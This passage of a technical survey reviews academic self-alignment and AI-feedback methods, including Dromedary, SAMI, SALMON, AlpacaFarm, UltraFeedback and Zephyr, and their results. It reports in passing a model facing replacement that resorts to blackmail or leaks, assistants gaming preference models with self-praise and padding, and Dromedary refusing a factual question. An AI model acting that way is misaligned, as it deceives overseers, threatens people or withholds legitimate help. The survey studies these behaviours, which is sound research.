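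The third stage, "principle engraving", trains the base model to answer this way without the long prompt. The team filtered out poor answers, which left 258,878 question-answer pairs. They then removed the principles, worked examples and thoughts, and fine-tuned the base model on what remained. Sun and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model did better on alignment tests than the prompted version.

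But its answers were often too short, and some repeated material from Wikipedia without addressing the question. The fourth stage, "verbose cloning", deals with this. The researchers prompted the engraved model to play an assistant that gives extensive, detailed answers, collected 358,777 of them, and trained the original base model on those. The short answers may have been partly due to the team's own setup, in which the principles and examples took up about 1,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) and each second-stage answer was capped at 256. A successor, Dromedary-2, had a longer context window and more elaborate examples, and did well without the fourth stage.

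People wrote 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and five examples for all this, which comes to fewer than 300 lines.

### Before or after

The first stage of Anthropic's Constitutional AI and Self-Align both end with supervised fine-tuning on answers that a model wrote with guidance from a set of principles. In Constitutional AI, the model answers first and then critiques its answer using a randomly chosen principle. In Self-Align, the model receives all the principles before answering and chooses which ones apply.

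Having the model choose the relevant principles before it answers has advantages for a small research group. With Self-Align, the model generates one short thought and one answer per prompt, compared with nine pieces of text for Anthropic's four rounds of critique and revision. It also doesn't have to find faults in its own answer, which Gemma and Qwen failed to do in Chacón Menke and Tan's tests.

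The drawbacks are that all the principles must fit in the prompt and that only the filter can correct a bad choice of principle. In one example that Sun and colleagues chose to show the method working, the question is which narcotic is the most lethal. The model generates the thought that narcotics are illegal, so it applies the ethics rule and declines to give any information. The question is factual and has an obvious safety use, and the reply is the kind of evasive answer that Anthropic had designed its critiques to remove.

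Sun and colleagues also argue that self-critique requires a model already trained with RLHF, while their method, Self-Align, does not. The claim about self-critique is a bit too strong, since according to Bai and colleagues any model trained to follow instructions will do, but Self-Align doesn't require that training either.

### Dromedary's scores

The main safety result comes from HHH (helpful, honest and harmless) Eval, which tests whether a model picks the better of two answers to a question. Alpaca, one of the comparison models, was trained on answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI assistant.

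| Share correct | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65b (base) | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Alpaca-65b | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Dromedary before lengthening | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Dromedary, final | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ChatGPT | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Dromedary scored much higher than its base model on harmlessness and came close to ChatGPT. The test has only about 50 questions per category, so the gain over the base model is roughly ten questions and the gap to ChatGPT about two. The test also measures whether a model can recognise the less harmful answer, which is easier than writing one. Sun and colleagues left human evaluation to future work.

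That comparison does not include Vicuna, a model trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, but Vicuna beat Dromedary in two others. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, 84% of Vicuna's answers were both true and informative, compared with 61% for Dromedary and 53% for LLaMA-65b, although this Vicuna had only 13 billion parameters. When GPT-4 compared the models' answers to a set of chat questions, it rated Dromedary above Alpaca and text-davinci-003 but below ChatGPT and Vicuna.

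The longer answers did worse on some measures, a drop that Sun and colleagues call a "verbose tax". The fourth stage raised the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative from 57% to 61%, but it lowered the share that were true from 74% to 72% and the overall HHH score from 0.85 to 0.83. These changes are small, and the researchers have no explanation for them.

Two failures that Sun and colleagues report are more worrying. When asked about today's weather in New York, Dromedary gave the city's population and land area. When asked to identify Zhiqing Sun, the paper's first author, it made up a professor in Santa Cruz. Two of the five worked examples show how to handle almost exactly these questions, by admitting to having no weather data and by asking for more context about an unknown person, so engraving evidently did not pass on even these lessons reliably.

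These scores are now of historical interest, since much smaller models from 2026 would beat both Dromedary and the ChatGPT of 2023. The lasting finding is that a base model, given a page of rules and a few examples, could generate enough decent data to be trained into an assistant.

### SAMI: making answers depend on the constitution

In *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels* (2024), Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford University wanted to drop the worked examples as well. They suspected that a base model already has a weak link between a principle and the behaviour it describes, and their method, SAMI, strengthens that link.

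Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. In this case it is how much an answer reveals about the constitution that was in the prompt when the model wrote it. If the model ignores its constitution, the answer reveals nothing and the mutual information is zero. Nobody can calculate the quantity exactly for a language model, so SAMI raises an estimate that serves as a lower bound. For one prompt $x$ and $C$ constitutions, with $y_j$ as the answer that the model wrote under constitution $c_j$, the objective is the average of

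$$\frac{1}{2C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_j \mid x, c_j)}{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k}\pi(y_k \mid x, c_j)} + \log\frac{\pi(y_j \mid x, c_j)}{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k}\pi(y_j \mid x, c_k)}\right)$$

The first fraction compares the answer with other answers under the same constitution, and the second compares the constitution with other constitutions for the same answer. Both are large when each answer is likely under its own constitution and unlikely under the others.

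Fränken and colleagues used two constitutions per prompt in training. Suppose constitution 1 asks for detailed help and constitution 2 for vague replies. The model writes answer 1 under the first and answer 2 under the second, and the researchers then compute the log-probability of each answer under each constitution:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution 1 | −10 | −13 |
| Constitution 2 | −12 | −11 |

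Each row and each column gives one comparison, with a loss of $-\log\sigma(\text{gap})$, the same function as in the preference-model loss. Under constitution 1, answer 1 leads by 3, for a loss of about 0.05. Under constitution 2, answer 2 leads by 1, for a loss of about 0.31. In each column, the answer is more likely under its own constitution by 2, for a loss of about 0.13. The four losses average about 0.15. A model that ignored the constitution would have an average loss of at least 0.69.

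Half of the total comes from the second row, so training would mostly push the model to prefer answer 2 to answer 1 when it is supposed to be vague. The correct pairing is known because the model wrote each answer under a known constitution, so nobody has to decide which answer is better.

SAMI trains the model on bad constitutions as well as good ones. The constitutions in the dialogue experiment covered all four combinations of helpful or unhelpful and harmless or harmful, and the harmful ones included instructions to disregard ethical and legal integrity. Dromedary users don't need to supply principles, but the SAMI experiments kept the constitution in the prompt, and training made the model better at following it. Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way could also learn to follow harmful principles.

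### Narrow wins and the risk of gibberish

The team tested SAMI on dialogue prompts from Anthropic's data and on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers and picked the one in each pair that better fit the constitution. The table gives the share of comparisons the model won after three rounds of training. Mixtral 8x7B is a larger base model from Mistral AI.

| Task | Trained model | Who wrote the principles | Against its own base model | Against Mistral 7B Instruct |
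|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, helpfulness prompts | Mistral 7B | Claude Opus | 66% | 54% |
| Dialogue, harmlessness prompts | Mistral 7B | Claude Opus | 77% | 57% |
| Summaries | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 71% | 47% |
| Summaries | Mistral 7B | Claude Opus | 70% | 44% |
| Summaries | Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 63% | 65% |
| Summaries | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude Opus | 62% | 68% |

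The gains over the base models are solid. Fränken and colleagues also claim that SAMI aligns models better than instruction tuning, which the last column hardly supports. Each figure is based on 250 prompts, so the standard error is about three percentage points, and 54% could easily be chance. On summaries, the trained Mistral 7B did slightly worse than the instruct model. The criterion also favoured SAMI, because GPT-4 judged how well answers followed a constitution of the kind SAMI had trained on.

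The summary experiments also tested whether a weak model can write the principles for a stronger one. The win rates barely depended on whether Mistral 7B Instruct or the much stronger Claude Opus had written them. In the abstract, Fränken and colleagues report a 65% win rate for Mixtral trained with Mistral's principles, but that is against Mistral itself, which Mixtral could already slightly beat before any training. Its 63% win rate against its own base model is a better measure of what SAMI added. These principles were also easy to write, since they only said that summaries should be brief and thorough. Writing good principles about manipulation or medical advice would be a harder test.

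A further experiment used Llama 3 70B and a more varied set of 20 principles, some silly, such as writing like a pirate or relying on emojis. The trained model beat the base model in 60% of comparisons on the 15 principles used in training and in 63% on the five that were not. When it reasoned in writing first, the figures were 68% and 67%. So the model had learned something about following summarisation principles in general.

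SAMI's objective rewards answers for being easy to tell apart, but not for making sense. With too much training, the model loses what it had learned and outputs gibberish. The penalty that RLHF uses against such drift did not help in early tests, so the team stopped training very early. Each round restarted from the base model, and the three rounds took two, four and six training steps, so the final Mistral 7B is only six steps away from the original. Such short training takes little compute but leaves little room for larger gains.

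### What "from scratch" means

Sun and colleagues use "from scratch" in their title to mean without relying on existing aligned models such as ChatGPT. They point out that Alpaca and Vicuna copied such models and so inherited the human labels behind them. Fränken and colleagues object that Sun's method, Self-Align, still depends on carefully chosen examples, though their own method also relies on something that Self-Align avoids.

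Self-Align's five worked examples are in ChatGPT's style. Several replies open with "As an AI language model", a phrase Dromedary picked up and used often. One gives September 2021, ChatGPT's cut-off date, as the limit of the assistant's knowledge. The principles drew partly on Anthropic's constitution and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In training, the team added 910 question-and-answer pairs, adapted from the Vicuna project, that teach the model to say who it is. For the chat comparison, they put two sample conversations in the prompt, one of them Vicuna's. The idea of how an assistant talks therefore came from existing assistants, though none of this amounts to copying ChatGPT's knowledge, and 910 pairs are few compared with 258,878.

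SAMI needed no examples of good answers, but Claude Opus wrote the dialogue principles, which the researchers then shortened by hand. Sun and colleagues' definition would count this as dependence on an aligned model. The dependence seems minor, because the principles are a few sentences long and a person could have written them in minutes. GPT-4's role matters even less, since it only judged the results and did not influence training.

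The base model itself is a bigger problem, because its training data probably included chatbot output. Fränken and colleagues print some of Mistral 7B's answers from before any SAMI training. Asked for pranks to play with a pen, the model apologised and said it could not provide any information on them. The prompt had described it as an assistant with a constitution, but a model can only respond like one if it has read something similar, and hardly anyone wrote this way before there were chatbots. Such apologies were common enough that the team discarded all training answers that began with "I'm sorry".

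Mistral 7B came out in September 2023, when the web already contained a lot of ChatGPT output. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that researchers cannot rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' output. It treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as relatively free of such output. LLaMA-65b is less likely to have this problem than Mistral 7B, because Meta released it only three months after ChatGPT. The problem has grown since then, as Del Pinal and colleagues' work with Qwen3.5 showed when the model produced refusals.

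### Base models that have never read a chatbot

One way to avoid this is to train a base model only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931. They wanted a conversation partner from the past and did not use a constitution, but they faced the same problem as Sun and colleagues in a purer form, because their base model had no examples of chatbots to imitate.

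Levine and colleagues first trained their historical base model on questions and answers taken from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides. The model still didn't follow instructions well, so they used DPO with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, which raised its average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned it on conversations between Claude Opus 4.6 and the model. They concede that the AI feedback introduced modern habits, and a smaller version of the model wrote in listicles after this training. They hope eventually to use their own historical base models as judges.

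Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were stricter. They trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on text from 1700 to 1913 and allowed its training answers to contain only words from a historical source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the". A program rejected every answer that broke the rule. Keeping modern knowledge out of the questions was harder. Claude Opus wrote the first 1,000, and people checked them. The team then trained their own base model to write more questions in the same way, and a language model judge filtered the results down to 287,860 question-answer pairs.

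So even a group that controlled every word of the answers relied on a modern assistant to write the first questions and on a language model to select the pairs. Researchers could perhaps avoid both by spending a few weeks writing 1,000 questions themselves, but self-alignment is supposed to save human labour. "From scratch" is probably best read as a claim about one input, such as human preference labels or another model's answers, and a paper that uses the phrase should specify which.

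### Later versions

Researchers now commonly have a model answer questions with a set of principles in its prompt, then train it on those answers without the principles, but they rarely start from a base model. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), for example, uses gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI had already trained as an assistant. The model answers with a constitution in its prompt, and the researchers then remove the constitution and train the model on the answers and reasoning that are consistent with it. Claude models write the questions and judge the answers in a later round of reinforcement learning.

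The Self-Align recipe does little for models that are already assistants. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, applied two versions of it to Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They tested the models on two collections of prompts that disguise harmful requests, and averaged the rate of safe answers to harmful prompts with the rate of proper answers to harmless ones. Self-Align changed this average by −4.5 to +5.5 percentage points.

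In their own method, the model looks at a few harmful and harmless examples, writes a guideline for telling them apart, revises it after seeing its own mistakes, and then learns to follow it without being shown it. On one of the two collections, this raised the average by 14.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 13.3 points for the 14-billion one, compared with 0.0 and 0.2 for the supervised version of Self-Align. The comparison is a little unfair to Self-Align, because Sun and colleagues designed it to turn a base model into an assistant, not to resist particular tricks. But it suggests that general principles add little once a model knows them, and that a guideline for the specific weakness works better.

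*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), from Apple and Johns Hopkins University, uses almost no outside models in training. A single model writes moral dilemmas, checks them, judges the answers and learns from them, using a document that the researchers adapted partly from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They call the starting model, Qwen 3.6-27B, their "base model", but it is a finished assistant with reasoning ability, and they say that the method assumes one. The term could easily mislead readers who compare this work with Dromedary.

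In one of their tests, the model manages a company's email and is about to be replaced, and the test measures how often it resorts to blackmail, leaks or worse. Supervised training on the model's own best answers reduced the rate from 79.1% to 3.8%. A simpler baseline reduced it to 11.6%. In that baseline, the model answered ordinary self-written prompts with the document in view, then trained on its reasoning and answers without the document, much as in Self-Align's second and third stages. On this test, Self-Align's 2023 idea therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and the elaborate dilemmas account for the rest. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of Anthropic's critique and revision on the same prompts, and their full method outperformed it.

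In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), mostly at EPFL, changed how the base model itself is trained. They started from the view that a base model learns to imitate many kinds of speakers and that later training assembles the assistant from them. If so, an assistant trained from an ordinary base model inherits values that nobody chose. They therefore inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the documents used to pretrain a 3-billion-parameter model. Each comment reflects on the preceding text in light of a constitution.

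Models that saw the comments from the start followed the constitution better than models that saw them only near the end, and they took the risky option in moral dilemmas less often. The advantage on the dilemmas was about 4 percentage points in a smaller experiment and 19 in the larger one. Adding the comments late was enough for jailbreak resistance. The benefits shrank when the later assistant training used ordinary answers that did not match the persona in the comments.

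This approach comes closer than Self-Align or SAMI to building values in from the beginning, but it requires control over all of a model's training, which few universities can afford even at 3 billion parameters. It also relies on an existing assistant, Qwen3.5-35B, which had already undergone its own safety training and wrote the comments for all 51.4 million documents.

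## Labelling preferences with a model and training on the labels

Self-Align and critique-and-revision both teach a model to imitate better answers. The second stage of CAI adds training on comparisons. A group that reproduces this stage has to choose a judge, write its instructions, decide how to record its judgments and pick a training algorithm. Most academic projects made at least three of these choices differently from Anthropic. By the end of 2023, the best-known open recipes used GPT-4 as the judge, and the instructions they gave it no longer covered harm.

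### What a verdict should record

Bai and colleagues trained their preference model on the judge's probabilities, which worked much better than plain wins and losses. The reason is easiest to see in the loss. If the judge gives answer A a probability of $p$, and $\Delta$ is A's score minus B's, the loss for that pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -p\,\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

This loss is lowest when $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The best gap between the two scores is therefore 1.39 for a verdict of 80% and 0.20 for a verdict of 55%. If the label records only which response won, $p$ is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, however uncertain the verdict was. The probabilities are only useful if they are well calibrated, meaning that verdicts of about 80% are right about 80% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that their judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

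Written reasoning made these probabilities too extreme. The judge's reasoning usually ended by stating which answer was better, so the judge gave the matching letter a probability near 1 even when the comparison was close. Assistants trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% helped more, so Anthropic used the narrower range. A 99% label then becomes 60%, which reduces the target gap in the formula from 4.6 to 0.41. The preference model still learns which answer the judge preferred, without learning that it was far better.

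Academic versions that use DPO usually drop all of this, because the standard DPO loss takes one winner and one loser. Zhang's Llama 3-8B experiment recorded only which answer GPT-4o chose, and Hugging Face's recipe had no judge at all. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) asked GPT-4 to judge the same pairs ten times each, which gives an idea of what is lost. On pairs where a small judge model had agreed with human annotators, GPT-4 gave its more frequent answer in 84% of the ten rounds on average. Where the small judge and the humans had disagreed, the figure was 66%, close to the 62% or so expected from ten coin tosses. DPO treats a single GPT-4 verdict on such a pair as a full win even though it is close to random.

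DPO's mathematics doesn't require this. The weighted loss above also works with the scaled difference between the two log-ratios in place of $\Delta$, and a group with an open-weight judge can read the probabilities without extra work.

### A preference model that reads the principles

Anthropic's preference model is trained on labels made using the constitution but doesn't take the constitution as input, so a developer who wants different standards has to relabel the pairs and retrain the model. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) made the principles part of the preference model's input, so rewriting them changes the scores without retraining. The group, which had earlier built Dromedary, used this method to train Dromedary-2 from Meta's Llama-2-70b base model.

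The researchers first trained Dromedary-2 with an improved version of Self-Align. The resulting model wrote two answers to each of about 9,800 prompts, then compared them under ten separate principles, including conciseness, honesty and creativity. Its score for each principle was the log-probability of choosing answer A minus the log-probability of choosing answer B. Language models often favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

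They also wrote an opposite for every principle. The opposite of conciseness, for example, tells the assistant to avoid addressing the task directly. For each training example, a program draws a few principles at random and swaps some of them for their opposites. The principle with the widest gap between the two answers decides the label. Sun and colleagues give this example:

| Principle | Score for A | Score for B | Version drawn | A's lead |
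|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | Normal | 1 |
| Ethical | 3 | 5 | Opposite | 2 |
| Specific | 6 | 5 | Normal | 1 |

Answer A wins because it leads by 2 on the reversed ethical principle. With the normal version, B would have won by 2, although the answers are the same. The preference model therefore has to use the principles in its prompt, because learning which answers are good in general isn't enough. The reversed principles also taught it to interpret prohibitions, which turned out to be useful.

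In the reinforcement learning stage, the preference model receives a prompt, an answer and three principles, and returns a score. The researchers drew the three principles at random from a new list of 14, but made the ethical principle more likely to be drawn for red-team prompts and the consistency principle more likely for reasoning problems.

### Correcting bad habits in writing

In early runs, the assistant learned three ways to score well without giving better answers. It offered general advice instead of a concrete solution, praised its own answer at the end, and explained more than it needed to, for instance by adding similar examples after solving a mathematics problem.

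Sun and colleagues wrote one extra principle against each habit and added it to the preference model's prompt. The principle against self-praise was that the assistant should "avoid commenting its own response". This required no new labels and no retraining of the preference model. The usual remedy in RLHF is to collect new human comparisons of the assistant's latest answers, which Anthropic and Meta had both done weekly.

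They tested this last correction on human comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. In one version of the test they added three sentences of self-praise, evidently to the worse answer in each pair. The preference model picked the better answer this often:

| Preference model | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with self-praise |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on principles | 71.8% | 56.3% |
| With helpfulness principles | 72.1% | 17.3% |
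| With the ban on self-praise | 69.8% | 89.8% |

The written ban clearly works, though it lowers accuracy on ordinary pairs by about two points. The 89.8% is an inflated measure of the preference model's judgment, because a model that simply marked down self-praise would get every pair right. The middle row is more troubling, because it shows that training on the model's own labels had made the preference model much easier to fool than before. Nobody would have known to write the ban without reading the assistant's answers and noticing the pattern. Sun and colleagues call the three corrections markedly effective, but they do not report how often the finished assistant praised itself with and without the ban.

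### Why human comparisons became less necessary

Anthropic's 2022 pipeline still needed human comparisons on helpfulness because its AI judge assessed only harm, and the least harmful answer is often a refusal. Kundu and colleagues' assistant became evasive when trained without those comparisons.

SALMON's judge had broader instructions. Only one of its ten principles concerns harm, and the others reward qualities such as accuracy, relevance and detail. Comparisons made under these principles favour useful answers, so reinforcement learning can make the assistant more helpful as well as safer. The starting model therefore doesn't need to have learned helpfulness from people.

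Dromedary-2 scored 7.37 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.88 for Llama-2-Chat-70b, which Meta built from the same base model using over 1.4 million human comparisons. Dromedary-2 scored 6.91 after Self-Align alone, so nearly all of its lead came from the feedback stage. Llama-2-Chat did better on AlpacaEval, winning 92.7% of comparisons against a fixed reference model, while Dromedary-2 won 88.3%.

Sun and colleagues say Dromedary-2 used no human preference annotations, which isn't quite right. Before training the preference model on their own labels, they trained it on 160,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's public data. The table above suggests that these comparisons account for much of the preference model's accuracy, since it was as accurate on ordinary pairs before it was given any principles as it was afterwards.

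The researchers also added a bonus for long answers to general questions, because their self-trained judge sometimes failed to identify the more helpful answer. They justify this by noting that both people and well-trained assistants tend to prefer longer answers. GPT-4 grades MT-Bench, so the bonus may account for some of the improvement in MT-Bench scores.

The method improved safety less. In a separate experiment, the team trained the Llama-2-70b base model with principles about harm. Its score on the harmlessness part of HHH Eval rose from 0.91 to 0.93, a difference of about one question. Llama-2-Chat scored 0.95. Training the base model with the helpfulness principles instead lowered its score to 0.88.

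### Simulating annotators with commercial models

Other groups paid to use a stronger model as the judge instead of having the model judge itself. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *AlpacaFarm*, but for a different purpose from Anthropic's. The team, mostly at Stanford, wanted a cheap simulation of human feedback so that researchers could compare training algorithms before spending money on human annotators.

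Good simulated annotators have to disagree with each other and contradict themselves, as people do. The team therefore created 13 of them by prompting several OpenAI models with different instructions and examples. For training, it also flipped a random 25% of the labels. Without the flipping, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker. A thousand comparisons cost $300 from crowdworkers, $12 from the simulated annotators used for evaluation and $6 from those used for training.

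The assistant trained on human labels improved for a while, then got worse as it learned to exploit errors in the preference model. Adding noise to the simulated labels reproduced this decline. Labels from a single GPT-4 prompt did not, so a researcher using them would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer.

As a simulation, AlpacaFarm worked well. It ranked the training methods and existing models in almost the same order as the human pipeline (a rank correlation of 0.98). But realistic labels are not the best ones to learn from. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model by reinforcement learning on different labels, and crowdworkers compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003:

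| Source of the training labels | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 44% |
| Crowdworkers | 55% |
| GPT-4 with a single prompt | 50% |
| The 13 simulated annotators, with flipped labels | 43% |

GPT-4's labels produced a little over half the improvement that human labels did, and the realistic simulation produced none. The standard errors are nearly two points, so the exact fraction is uncertain. The crowdworkers in this test came from the same small pool that had supplied the human labels, which may have given the model trained on those labels an advantage.

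### From harm principles to quality ratings

UltraFeedback, a dataset made by a group from Tsinghua University and several companies, including Tencent, brought AI feedback into wide use. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) attributed the open-source community's slow adoption of feedback training to the scarcity of large, varied preference datasets. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public sources and had each one answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4.

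GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a reason for each rating. The prompt described what each score meant and included all four answers together so that GPT-4 would rate them by the same standard. This produced over a million pieces of feedback, including a written critique of each answer.

UltraFeedback still uses principles, but it gives them to the models that write the answers. Each model received a randomly chosen principle in its prompt, which made the answers more varied. The judge instead received four rating scales, none of them about harm. Cui and colleagues also deliberately left out safety conversations and warned that models trained on the data could still behave unethically when provoked. They wanted to improve open chat models, which lacked human feedback on general quality.

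Splitting quality into four ratings seems to have helped. A preference model that used their average matched people's choices 71.0% of the time across four human datasets, compared with 69.9% for one that used a single overall rating. On the one dataset that neither model had trained on, the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%. Cui and colleagues point out a flaw in the comparison. GPT-4 gave the overall ratings to one answer at a time but saw four answers together when it gave the separate ratings, which may explain the difference.

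Hugging Face then used the UltraFeedback ratings in a training method that a university could run. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned Mistral 7B for chat on UltraChat conversations. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they then paired the answer with the highest average rating with a rejected answer picked at random from the other three, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 processors. The final model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, above the 6.86 they list for Llama-2-Chat-70b, a model ten times its size.

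Converting the ratings to pairs discards most of the information in GPT-4's ratings. Suppose four answers have average ratings of 4.5, 4.3, 3 and 2. Zephyr's procedure may pair the 4.5 with the 4.3 or with the 2, and DPO treats both pairs the same way. Tunstall and colleagues chose the rejected answer at random, instead of always taking the worst, to increase variety and make the task harder. None of the answers came from the model being trained.

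Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that Zephyr does not address safety. They considered harmlessness harder to teach this way because suitable synthetic data was difficult to prepare.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, soon adopted the recipe. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced its Tülu 2 models, whose preference training also used UltraFeedback and DPO. Nathan Lambert co-wrote both papers. In a post with the same title as the Tülu 2 paper, Ivison (2023) describes DPO as one of several recent advances that the team tested and incorporated, aiming to give the community an open equivalent of ChatGPT.

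The change in the second stage between December 2022 and late 2023 looks like this:

| Project | Judge | What the judge looks for | Label | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Base model | One of 16 principles about harm | Probability | Preference model, then reinforcement learning |
| SALMON | The model itself, after Self-Align | Ten principles, one about harm | Winner on the most decisive principle | Preference model that reads principles, then reinforcement learning |
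| AlpacaFarm | Several OpenAI models | General quality | Winner, with 25% flipped | Six methods compared |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Four aspects of quality | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Preference model, then reinforcement learning |
| Zephyr | GPT-4, through UltraFeedback | The same four aspects | Best answer against a random other | DPO |

All five count as RLAIF in the loose academic sense. Only SALMON kept a list of principles that a developer could edit to change the result. A user of UltraFeedback can see the rating scales, but one who disagrees with how GPT-4 rated helpfulness would have to pay for new ratings. GPT-4 also wrote some of the answers, so part of the improvement may come from imitating GPT-4.

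### How close the labels come to human ones

The best-known direct comparison is Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). Lee and colleagues trained models on human labels and on labels from a language model for three text-generation tasks, and people preferred the two kinds of model at similar rates. This is a better result for AI feedback than AlpacaFarm's five-point deficit. The two studies used different tasks, judges and starting models, so their results do not contradict each other, but they suggest that how well AI labels compare with human labels depends on the task.

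Lee and colleagues also found that the judge doesn't have to be stronger than the model it trains. AI feedback still helped when the two were the same size, and even when the judge was the same model that training started from. This is useful to groups that can't or won't pay for a commercial judge, and it supports SALMON's use of one model in both roles.

Lee and colleagues' other main finding was that they got better results by skipping the preference model and asking the judge for a score directly during reinforcement learning. This avoids the errors that arise when one model learns to copy another's verdicts, such as those Kundu and colleagues saw in their smaller preference models. But the judge then has to run throughout training, which would be costly with a large commercial model.

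It is hard for a model to agree closely with people because people disagree so much with each other. Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with each student 59.7% of the time on average, and the students agreed with one another between 55% and 58% of the time. By this measure GPT-4 was as good as another student. It was weaker on reasoning, though. On questions about code, mathematics and logic, it declared fewer ties than the students did and more often marked Cui and colleagues' model as the loser. When an expert worked out the correct answers, the resulting verdicts closely matched the students'.

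That version of GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current judges are far better at mathematics. But however good the judge is, its agreement rate does not distinguish random errors from a consistent bias. The difference matters because random errors partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, while a model trained on biased labels learns the bias.

### A judge with 125 million parameters

Tao and Li, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, used OPT-125M, a model several hundred times smaller than Anthropic's judge. They trained it with DPO on part of Anthropic's human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. It then labelled the remaining pairs, with the human labels hidden. It scored each answer by the log-ratio from DPO, multiplied by $\beta$, and labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred.

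The researchers trained larger models on these labels and compared them with models trained on the original human labels for the same pairs. The tiny judge's labels worked about as well as the human labels, or better, for models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, including Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Replacing the judge with a trained model of 1.3 or 8 billion parameters made little difference. The results were still close when only a sixteenth of the pairs had human labels.

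This result is less surprising than it sounds, because OPT-125M was trained on labels from the same crowdworkers it replaced. It shows that a few thousand human comparisons can replace many more, but not that a tiny model can apply a principle. OPT-125M is not given a constitution, so a developer who wanted different values would need new human labels. Tao and Li also report that OPT-125M was a better judge than GPT-4, but GPT-4 was given only a prompt and had not been trained on these crowdworkers' choices.

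The measurements also have weaknesses. The main one is the score from a large preference model, which may have the same biases as the judge. The other is a comparison by GPT-4 on just 100 prompts, in which the two kinds of student performed about equally. With so few prompts, the comparison could miss a real difference of several points.

One of Tao and Li's checks suggests that the labels may not matter much in this setup. The judge agreed with people on only 60.6% of pairs. Tao and Li trained one student on all of the judge's labels and another only on those that contradicted the human labels. The second student still improved on the untrained model about 69% as much as the first did. Tao and Li explain this partly by the poor quality of the human labels, since the judge's choice got the higher score in 44.3% of the disagreements. But both students also went through supervised fine-tuning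 on the chosen answers before DPO, and an untrained model would probably improve from imitating either answer in most pairs. Comparing them with a student that had only the fine-tuning would show how much the preferences added.

A judge of this size would probably also fail on subtle traits such as a desire for power, as much larger preference models did in Kundu and colleagues' tests.

### Judges in 2025 and 2026

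A commercial model is cheap and easy to use as a judge, but it makes the research depend on a company. The company can withdraw the version that made the labels, and outsiders cannot examine how the model produced them. Dubois and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach assumes a judge much more powerful than the model being trained. No such judge exists for the most capable models, the case that motivated Anthropic's work on AI supervision.

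Commercial models are still common as judges. Zhang used GPT-4o in 2025, and in 2026 Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to train their model of pre-1931 English. The main change is that open-weight models are now good enough to replace them. The Swiss Apertus project used Qwen3-32B as its judge in 2025 and Qwen3.6-27B in 2026. Anyone can download these judges and repeat the labelling, although their own training remains partly undisclosed.

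For controversial prompts only, Apertus's charter and probability-weighted scores also brought back two features of the 2022 method that UltraFeedback and Zephyr had dropped.

Some training has also moved from preference labels to checks by a program. *Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2's successor to Tülu 2, follows preference training with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is right. This suits mathematics, where GPT-4 had been a poor judge in 2023. It does not help with most questions of harm, because a program cannot check those answers.

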